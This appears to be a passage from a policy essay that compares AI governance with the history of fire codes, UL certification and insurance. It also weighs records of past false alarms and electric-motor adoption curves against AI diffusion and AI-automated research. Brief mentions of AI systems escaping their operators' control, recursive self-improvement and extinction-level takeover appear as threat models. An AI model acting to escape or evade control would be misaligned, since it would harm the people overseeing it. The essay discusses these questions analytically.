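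An electrician has to install the switch as the code requires, and a local inspector checks the work. The laboratory relies on the inspector to catch good switches that are wired badly, and the inspector relies on the laboratory because no inspector can take every switch apart. An owner who ignores the code may be breaking the law, and may pay more for insurance or fail to get it. Committees revise the code every three years to deal with new equipment and with hazards that fires and accidents have revealed.

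Insurers also put pressure on whole towns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule that scores a community from 0 to 105.5 on its fire department, water supply and emergency communications. Property owners in a town with a better score pay lower premiums, which gives them a reason to support spending on fire engines.

### The Iroquois Theatre

On 30 December 1903, a stage light set fire to a curtain at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago during a packed matinee. The theatre had opened five weeks earlier, and its playbill called it "absolutely fireproof". The fire killed 602 people, many of them children.

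Almost every protection failed. The theatre's fireman threw powder from tin tubes sold as extinguishers, but the flames were already too high. The asbestos curtain that should have sealed off the stage stuck partway down, and a chemist later found that it was largely wood pulp. Someone had fastened the roof vents shut. When performers opened a back door to escape, the rush of air sent a fireball over the stage and into the upper seats. Some exits were locked, some were hidden behind draperies, and some doors opened inwards against the crowd. The theatre had no telephone or fire alarm, so a stagehand had to run to the nearest fire station.

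"Fireproof" was a fair description of the structure, but that did not protect the people inside. The building was made mostly of steel, brick and cement, as a city official said the day after the fire. It survived and reopened as a music hall nine months later.

Some of these faults were already illegal. Chicago required sprinklers and a separate stairway for each balcony, and the Iroquois had neither. A fire captain noticed the missing sprinklers and alarms before the opening, but his superior told him nothing could be done. Chicago Public Library's *Absolutely Fireproof* lists bribery and disregard of the fire code among the causes of the disaster.

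Within days the city closed all its theatres for safety improvements. The council then tightened the rules, and New York and other cities followed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A 1903 Fire at a Chicago Theater Killed 602 People*. Chicago later required clearly marked exits and outward-opening doors in every public building.

The fire also changed how UL worked. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* quotes Merrill's complaint that the extinguishers were ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tube, sold for $3. Buyers couldn't easily tell them from real ones, which helped persuade Merrill to introduce the UL label in 1906.

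Stricter laws alone would not have saved the audience, because the theatre was breaking the laws Chicago already had. Anyone who cites fire codes in favour of AI regulation should also say who would inspect AI companies, and whether the inspectors could stop a launch that a company badly wanted.

### How much safer

The NFPA estimates that fires killed about 6,500 civilians in the United States in 1980 and about 3,700 in 2019. The population grew by 45% over that period, so the death rate fell by about 60%. Codes account for some of the decline, partly because many require smoke alarms, but Americans also smoked much less by 2019.

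Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving an electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. They link this drop to the arc-fault interrupter, a device that cuts the current when it detects dangerous sparking. UL introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the electrical code began to require it in 1999. Government engineers had estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires.

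The device probably didn't cause most of the roughly 27% fall, because wiring rules apply mainly to new work and most older houses would not have had one. The figures fit the view that codes save lives, but a comparison of two years can't separate a code's effect from everything else that changed.

### Franklin, Merrill and the AI insurers

The people who most often apply this history to AI want to sell insurance for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It planned to offer a safety standard for AI agents, audits against it, and liability cover. Fortune (2025) reports that Rune Kvist, a founder who used to work at Anthropic, traced the idea to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, UL and the crash tests that car insurers developed.

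The standard, AIUC-1, covers safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Kvist told VentureBeat that to test a customer-service agent, AIUC would try thousands of times to make it say something racist, pay an undeserved refund or leak another customer's data. UL's early engineers also tried to break products to find out how they failed.

Kvist uses the comparison to argue against relying on government. In The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), Kvist calls top-down regulation too slow, because the European Union began drafting its AI law in 2021 and much has changed since. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, says Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". The history of wiring only partly supports this argument. Insurers led the work and moved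 faster than the federal government, but Pittsburgh and Massachusetts were using the law before the national code existed.

Trout and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers, give the law a larger role. In a July 2026 report, they propose that insurers share data on AI incidents, support common standards and charge less for systems that do well in tests. They also recommend that governments should require companies to disclose severe incidents and should consider recognising good private standards. Current policies pay at most $50 million, but they argue that a large company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, though only if insurers work together.

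*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further and proposes that insurers refuse to cover any AI system without a certificate. It argues that a system nobody will insure is commercially unusable. Insurers would in effect issue licences, at least to companies that can't operate without insurance.

UL Solutions, a listed company and one of three organisations descended from Merrill's laboratory, also entered the market in November 2025 with a certification service for AI-powered products. In March 2026 it announced the first certificates under a framework called UL 3115, for an energy management system and a platform that runs smart buildings (UL Solutions, 2026). This is a natural extension of its old work, because the AI is part of a product with a known purpose. It is much less clear what a laboratory would certify about a general-purpose model that can write software, give medical advice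 and run other programs.

### Who pays for the verdict

AIUC and UL Solutions both profit if companies come to believe they need a certificate. Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which maintains one of the four AI standards their report compares. Benjamin Mann of Anthropic has invested in AIUC, whose customers may use Anthropic's models.

Kvist argues for independent testing by saying that nobody would rely on Goldman Sachs to judge its own bonds. But companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and before 2008 those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that later failed. UL has had a similar arrangement since 1917, when it separated financially from the insurers and began charging manufacturers for tests. As a safeguard, it charged them whether or not their products passed. It also took pride in not acting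 as a consultant to manufacturers whose products failed. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, however, offers training and advice alongside its assessments.

An insurer has more reason than a rating agency to be strict, because it loses money when it approves something dangerous. So AIUC's plan to sell audits and insurance together could make its audits more honest, if whoever sets the pass mark also bears a good share of the losses.

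### Established firms and cheap rivals

Opponents of AI regulation often say that rules protect established companies, and the delegates of 1896 worried about this too. General Electric and Westinghouse had representatives at the meeting, but Western Electric, another manufacturer, did not. The architect Alfred Stone asked whether electrical manufacturers should belong to the new organisation. A committee decided that they could take part in everything except votes on the rules. If AI standards followed this precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic could advise on them but not vote.

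Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that costly standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he thought British rules had done in London. Brophy worried more about men who were not "legitimately in the business" and did wiring for less than it cost to do properly. Some of these men were surely dangerous, but a rule that stops them also protects established contractors from cheaper competitors. AI standards could have both effects. Repeated testing would be a small expense for a company the size of OpenAI but a large one for a start-up, so the cost of a certificate matters as well as what it requires.

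### Rules written after funerals

Codes often improved only after people had died. The NFPA began work on its main code for protecting people inside buildings after the 1911 Triangle factory fire in New York, which killed 146 garment workers, many of them trapped by locked doors. If AI can cause irreparable harm, waiting for an accident before writing rules would be a poor approach. But this is more an objection to the timing of codes than to the codes themselves. Merrill wanted to test equipment before it reached the public, and the fair's director strengthened its fire protection after insurers considered refusing to cover it in 1892, the year before it opened.

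Testing in advance finds only the dangers that somebody thinks to test for. UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It protected people from fire, but its fibres later killed many of those who mined, made or removed it. When Merrill tested asbestos paper in 1894, he checked whether it burned and whether it insulated, but not what happened to people who breathed it in.

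Trout and colleagues consider speed the main weakness of the electrical comparison. By their account, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, while the electrical code changes every three years. AIUC revises its standard quarterly, which helps, but wires are also easier to write rules for than AI agents. Kennelly's reasoning still applies to copper wire because copper heats up the same way it did in 1896. A test of an AI agent covers one version, which the developer may replace within weeks.

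### Losses too large to insure

Insurers could influence the Chicago fair because its organisers needed cover, but they may have less influence over AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from an American industry body to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and many are doing so. An exclusion makes a system safer only if its owner can't do without the insurance. The largest technology companies can insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks.

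Insurers also fear many losses at once. Three companies supply over 80% of the AI models that businesses use, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers, much as one fire could spread through a city of wooden houses. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary policies exclude failures in the underlying model. That is prudent for an insurer, but the excluded failures include the ones people fear could cause a catastrophe.

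Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, proposes that AI companies cover the largest risks by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Trout argues that an insurer with a lot to lose will study rare disasters, monitor its customers and demand safeguards. Trout was answering Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will set prices in a way that makes AI companies safer. Trout accepts that insurance can make people careless, because someone else will pay, and adds that cyber insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. As a remedy, Trout proposes legislation that requires disclosure and makes clear who is liable.

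The evidence that insurers can handle catastrophic risk comes from nuclear power rather than wiring. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate was impressive, but the reactors were already running and the insurers knew what kind of accident they were pricing. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim. Even in a smaller disaster, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster costs twice that limit or a thousand times as much.

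## Whether past false alarms are evidence about AI

A list of old scares is persuasive because it seems to show that people keep predicting disasters that don't happen. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a list that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and James Lewis and John Mueller argue from similar lists. Writing the argument as a calculation makes its assumptions easier to see.

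### One in thirty

In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimated chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate is never zero. Suppose someone lists 28 alarms about technology, all of them false. Then *s* is 0 and *n* is 28, and the estimated chance that the next alarm is true is 1/30, or about 3.3%.

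This is a legitimate way to reason. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post answering people who dismiss AI safety researchers as doomsday prophets, concedes that the argument is technically valid, though weak. But if the alarm is about extinction, 1 in 30 is a large risk, far larger than Lewis or Mueller seems to believe. A longer list would lower it, to 1 in 102 after 100 false alarms, but the length depends partly on who is counting, since one person might list fear of video games once and another might list it once for every decade.

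The rule also assumes that the list is a fair sample of alarms and that each past case is equally informative about the next one. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### Warnings that proved right

Pessimists Archive collects technophobia and moral panics, so the share of false alarms in its collection can't show how often warnings are false. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects the opposite kind of case, hazards that people recognised early and acted on late. Its first volume (2001) dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain did not ban the material completely until 1999. The second volume (2013) has a chapter on lead in petrol. Scientists warned in the 1920s that the lead would slowly poison the public, but some drivers could still buy leaded petrol in 2021.

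The first volume dates the warning about CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone, to 1974. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Anyone who judges a warning only by whether the disaster arrived would count this one as a false alarm. Y2K is hard to classify for a similar reason. Quiggin would count it as a false alarm, but many of the engineers who did the repairs would not.

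A fair estimate of how often warnings about technology come true needs a list of warnings that weren't chosen for their outcomes. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports asking several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology and finding none. The nearest thing is a study of smaller dangers by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies about health from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had picked them because they were controversial. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next warning is true at 19 in 33, or about 58%.

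Neither that figure nor 1 in 30 is a forecast about AI, because a warning about a food dye is very different from a warning about extinction. But comparing the two shows how much the answer depends on who drew up the list.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the first volume of *Late lessons* asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for examples themselves (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, 2013). They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them in a few works on overblown scares, and checked each one against scientific reviews.

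They counted a case as genuine only if it met two conditions, and four cases did. First, regulators had to have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it. Ordering more research was not enough. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" (67 to 95%) that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
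| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 6 or 7, depending on how one counts nuclear power | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner list nuclear power among the seven narrowly defined risks, though they note that it would also fit under alarms that led to no regulation, because the United States never formally stopped new plants.

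The actual false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to ruin much of the crop. In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. The Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow companies to irradiate food, which kills germs. In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill and one died. About 40 million people received the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

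More than four of the 88 alarms were false in the ordinary sense. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that fear is left out of the four only because no regulator acted on it. Hansen and Tickner also set a strict test for harmlessness, and classed even genetically modified organisms as undecided.

The chapter is based on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox objected that they had labelled very uncertain risks as real. He said they had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argued that such criteria could make even an imaginary risk look real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen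 and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

Cox's criticism weakens that conclusion, but it doesn't justify the 1 in 30 figure. Laplace's rule gives a figure that low only if no more than two of the 88 risks were real. The list includes damage to the ozone layer, asbestos in schools, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. It also consists entirely of cases that somebody had offered as false alarms.

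### What survivors can count

A record of extinction predictions is also flawed because it can never show that one came true, since nobody would be left to record it.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom made this point about natural disasters. Observers always find that their own planet has survived, so its survival does not seem to rule out a universe in which most neighbourhoods are sterilised every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people therefore systematically underestimate such dangers. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends the idea to prophets: "For all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

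Humanity's survival is evidence about how dangerous past threats were, even though only survivors can consider it. Suppose humanity had faced ten separate dangers. If each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have survived all ten about once in a thousand tries. If each had a 1% chance, it would have survived all ten about nine times in ten. Our survival is therefore much better evidence for the 1% figure.

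The philosopher Teruji Thomas defends this view in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas grants that, given that we have survived, the past will tend to contain fewer potentially fatal events than their true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a fair guide.

Survivorship also excuses only failed predictions of extinction. *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* describes a simulation of 100,000 worlds that suffer random disasters. Survivors' records were badly misleading about extinction but only slightly so about lesser disasters. When the worst disasters did lasting damage, an average observer put the chance of the most severe survivable disasters at about half its true value. Plenty of people would have survived to record the famines predicted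 on Lewis's list, so those predictions did fail.

The dispute about survivorship bias matters little for AI. Humanity has never shared the planet with an AI more capable than people, so our survival so far is not evidence about that danger. Using a method that avoids the bias, Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that natural planet-sterilising catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. They add that this limit does not generally apply to disasters that new technology makes possible.

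Tegmark and Bostrom found one exception. Some people had feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature at least a thousand times as often, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion. The past is convincing evidence here because the same kind of event had already happened many times without harm, but there is no comparable natural record for advanced AI.

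### How much a panic tells us

Some people treat the panic about AI as a reason to relax, but it is one only if people are more likely to panic over something harmless than over something harmful.

Imagine 2,000 new technologies, of which 100, or 5%, will do serious harm. People panic over 95% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 panics over harmful technologies and 1,710 over harmless ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a technology is harmful once people have panicked over it:

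(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.3%

In this example, the probability of real danger was 5% before anyone panicked. Nearly all the panics are false alarms, and someone could compile a long list of them, but a new panic should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger in either direction.

Panic would be reassuring only if people panicked less often over harmful technologies than over harmless ones. If they panicked over only 30% of the harmful ones, the chance of harm after a panic would fall to 30 in 1,740, or 1.7%. This is conceivable, since asbestos and leaded petrol did much of their damage while most people paid little attention. But Mazur's cases don't support it. Resources reports that warnings hyped by sources or journalists were as likely to be valid as the rest. It also reports that warnings proved right more often when they came from normal research at a recognised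 scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. Researchers, companies and campaigners have all warned about AI, so the source of the warnings doesn't settle much either.

### Which record to use

In *The AI Messiah*, Ryan Briggs puts fear of AI in the same class as religious prophecies of the end of the world, which have always failed. A commenter replied that the Aztecs could have dismissed a warning about invaders on the same grounds shortly before Europeans destroyed their civilisation. Many other peoples have suddenly faced an enemy with superior technology, and the commenter thought this was at least as similar to AI as Christian prophecy is. People who argue about AI online call such exchanges "reference class tennis". They have many other classes to choose from, since AI resembles radio as a medium, the power loom as a machine, the atom bomb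 as a weapon and, as something like a new species, the first humans to reach a continent.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tries to combine several classes, including the share of large animals that vanished soon after people arrived. Some classes get less weight, partly by intuition. One way the paper combines the estimates is a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Freitas Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme value. Using several classes is more honest than picking one, but the choice of average can matter as much as the history. If one class implies a 50% risk and another, equally weighted, implies a risk of one in a million, their ordinary average is about 25% and their geometric mean is about 0.07%.

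Counting disasters instead of alarms avoids having to decide which fears to include. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of one starting each year and nearly a one in five chance each decade. Events that killed 10% were ten times rarer. All of these events were epidemics, wars or famines, so they provide little evidence about AI acting on its own, but they refute the idea that predictions of mass death never come true.

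A better way to choose between reference classes is to ask why the old cases ended as they did. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer through a mechanism that appears not to operate in humans. The corn blight returned in 1971 but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Hansen and Tickner found few parallels among their four false alarms. None of these reasons is a reason to expect AI to be safe. The swine flu case also shows that an unbroken record can mislead. Officials expected an epidemic in 1976 partly because every earlier new strain of flu had caused one.

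### A higher standard of proof

Skeptics can argue that because people have so often been confident and wrong about doom, anyone who predicts it again should have to offer better evidence. This is a more modest claim than saying that past false alarms show AI to be safe.

This is right as a rule about what to believe. Someone who starts with a 1 in 30 chance that AI is dangerous (odds of 29 to 1 against) would need evidence 29 times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, just to reach even odds. In the example of the 2,000 technologies, panic was only about 1.06 times as likely for a dangerous technology as for a safe one, so no amount of newspaper alarm would be enough. Repeated experiments in which capable systems escaped their operators' control might be enough. The rule applies most strongly to people and methods that have failed before. A forecaster who wrongly predicted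 famine by extending a population curve deserves less trust when extending another curve, but that failure is little reason to doubt an argument about how AI systems acquire goals.

Deciding what to do requires a different standard. According to a National Academies publication, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that the right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as how likely it is. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, Page thought, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety might be enough to justify action. At the skeptics' own figure of 1 in 30, a precaution that reliably worked would be worth taking if the disaster would do more than 30 times as much harm as the precaution, so even that figure can justify expensive measures against extinction.

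Page's rule is easy to abuse because anyone can make a threat sound large enough to outweigh any doubt. Precautions also do harm. The swine flu campaign killed some people, and fear of the MMR vaccine led some British parents to leave their children unprotected. That is a good reason to look for precautions that do little harm if the alarm is false. In 1976 one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, the head of the disease control agency and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break in the meeting because they thought too many people might fall ill and die before the stored vaccine reached them.

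## Whether AI spreads at the pace of earlier technologies

Electric motors took about forty years to replace steam power in American factories. If AI spreads as slowly, governments and firms will have years to notice what goes wrong and respond. US business surveys now cover enough time for a rough check of how fast AI is spreading.

### The curve for electric motors

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts give in. A logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S, describes this pattern. If *p* is the share of users after *t* years, then

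ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *kt*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. *a* sets the starting point, and the growth constant *k* sets the speed.

Electric motors supplied 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and roughly 50% in 1919. The log odds of those shares are −2.94 and 0, a rise of 2.94 in 20 years, so the logistic growth rate *k* is about 0.147 a year. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so going from 50% to 95% takes another 20 years, making 40 years from 5% to 95%.

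The curve fits the historical record fairly well. It gives 19% for 1909 and 81% for 1929, compared with actual shares of 25% and 78%.

### The same sum for American firms

The US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share saying yes grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. A Federal Reserve note (2026) implies that the share was around 9% in mid-2025, so it had been a little over 5% a year earlier. Those figures give a *k* of about 0.56, nearly four times that of electric motors. At that rate, the share would take about 11 years to go from 5% to 95%.

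The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped. Poleg warns in *Firms using AI* against treating this jump as pure growth. Joining the two series would make it look as if AI use had doubled in six months and the whole adoption curve would take less than four years.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 under the new wording. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was just over 21%, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures reported by TechInformed. If those readings are half a year apart, *k* is about 0.38, and adoption takes about 15 years to rise from 5% to 95%. Half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2029, and 95% by 2037.

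Small errors in the two readings would change this estimate considerably because the readings are so close together. If the true figures were 19% and 20%, AI would be spreading slightly more slowly than electric motors did. If they were 17% and 22%, the curve would take only nine years. Businesses were not planning a sudden jump. In the surveys up to May 2026, 20 to 23% expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

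Fifteen years would still be much less time than factory owners had to adapt to electricity. Americans also wrote their first national wiring code in 1897, before electric motors drove 5% of factory machinery. The share of firms using AI passed 5% in about 2024.

### Using AI and reorganising around it

The electricity figures are shares of the power that drove machines, while the Census figures count firms. If historians had counted factories the same way, a mill with one small electric motor and a hundred steam-driven looms would have qualified as a full user of electricity.

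Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the AI figure from 18% to 32%. Surveys of individuals give a higher figure still, with about 41% of respondents saying they used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen. None of these figures measure how long people use AI. Hours of use would be a better counterpart to horsepower, but the Census question counts a firm that uses AI for ten minutes a week the same as one that uses it all day.

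The working paper reports that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. That means only about 8% of all firms used it in more than three. The most common tasks for generative AI were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Two thirds of users relied on AI only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

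This fits the electricity pattern well. Most firms have added AI to work they already did, much as factory owners first attached motors to their old shafts. Businesses that used AI more broadly tended to perform better, as David's account of the factories would predict, though successful businesses may simply have more money to spend on it. The wider economy also looked normal. Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, even though their jobs had seemed vulnerable.

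The comparison with electricity doesn't fit the speed of first use, because a firm can start using AI without buying a generator or waiting for a new building. The working paper found workers using AI in some firms that had not formally adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that quick reorganisation would count against their thesis, but neither quick access nor a high share of firms using AI is evidence of that.

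### Common ground with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, disputes that pattern for more advanced systems. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

The two sides still agree on a good deal. In July 2025 some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They then published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with help from the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The statement depends on the idea of strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually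 everything they do faster and more cheaply.

Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, automating one part of a job leaves people to do the rest, and firms hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the results. Both also think strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They expected AI to match human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but would not have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

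Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They don't expect either, because they think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory alone and would need a long exchange between the system and the real world, which would limit the pace.

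*AI 2027* does not give an equally definite test, but the three authors who signed the statement have changed their forecasts. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario was published. By the time of the statement, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events in between. Their view does imply a test, since they expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If AI research were fully automated and progress hardly sped up, they would be wrong about the most important step.

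Everyone on both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that already looks too cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs, though it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

### AI in AI research

The electricity pattern fits AI worst on self-improvement. AI systems now do a considerable amount of the work of improving AI, whereas factory motors did not design better motors.

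In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed on their own an estimated 23% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. The agents' performance also varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

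OpenAI also measures hours of use, and in October its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This figure measures only activity, and researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgment. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

A reader of the joint statement had asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60 or 70% of the work of AI research but people still had to supply the creative ideas. OpenAI's staff gave a partial answer in the autumn. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

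At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The company weights tasks by the time people would need for them, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Putting those two figures into the logistic curve gives this comparison:

| What spread | Period | Change | *k* per year | Time from 5% to 95% |
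|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory drive | 1899–1919 | 5% to about 50% | 0.147 | 40 years |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 2024–2025 | about 5% to 9% | 0.56 | 11 years |
| US firms using AI in any function | winter to spring 2026 | 18% to 21% | 0.38 | 15 years |
| Anthropic's AI research led by Claude | February–August 2026 | under 1% to 26% | at least 7 | under 10 months |

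The last row is a poor forecast because it extrapolates from only two readings from one company. It projects that Claude will lead half the work by October 2026 and 95% by March 2027. The hardest tasks may also come last, which would slow the growth. But even if the true rate is ten times lower, AI is spreading through this kind of work faster than through American business as a whole.

Even if AI does more of the work, research may not advance faster, because something else may hold it up. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining this question at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about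 80% of it to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR ran no controlled experiment, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier ones. Even so, a doubling counts against the joint statement's prediction that, before strong AGI, automation would speed up research but not dramatically. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

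People outside the companies could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models can argue that, apart from one jump, the pace has hardly changed. The case for acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that AI will be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028, according to Thompson, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

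The *AI 2027* forecasters gave later dates for strong AGI, between 2030 and 2035, but that was before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of their scenario. The acceleration surprised METR's own team, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much longer wait. They said in the joint statement that people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

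These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. An AI could match the best AI researchers long before it could replace a nurse or a plumber. A late median also leaves room for an early arrival. *AI 2027* presented strong AGI in 2027 as plausible, even though all three of its medians were later. Someone who expects a slow transition can therefore still have good reason to prepare for a fast one.

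### Whether danger has to wait for adoption

Slow adoption protects people from harms that grow as more places use AI, such as mass unemployment or faulty decisions by banks and hospitals. It would protect them from a catastrophe only if the catastrophe required wide adoption.

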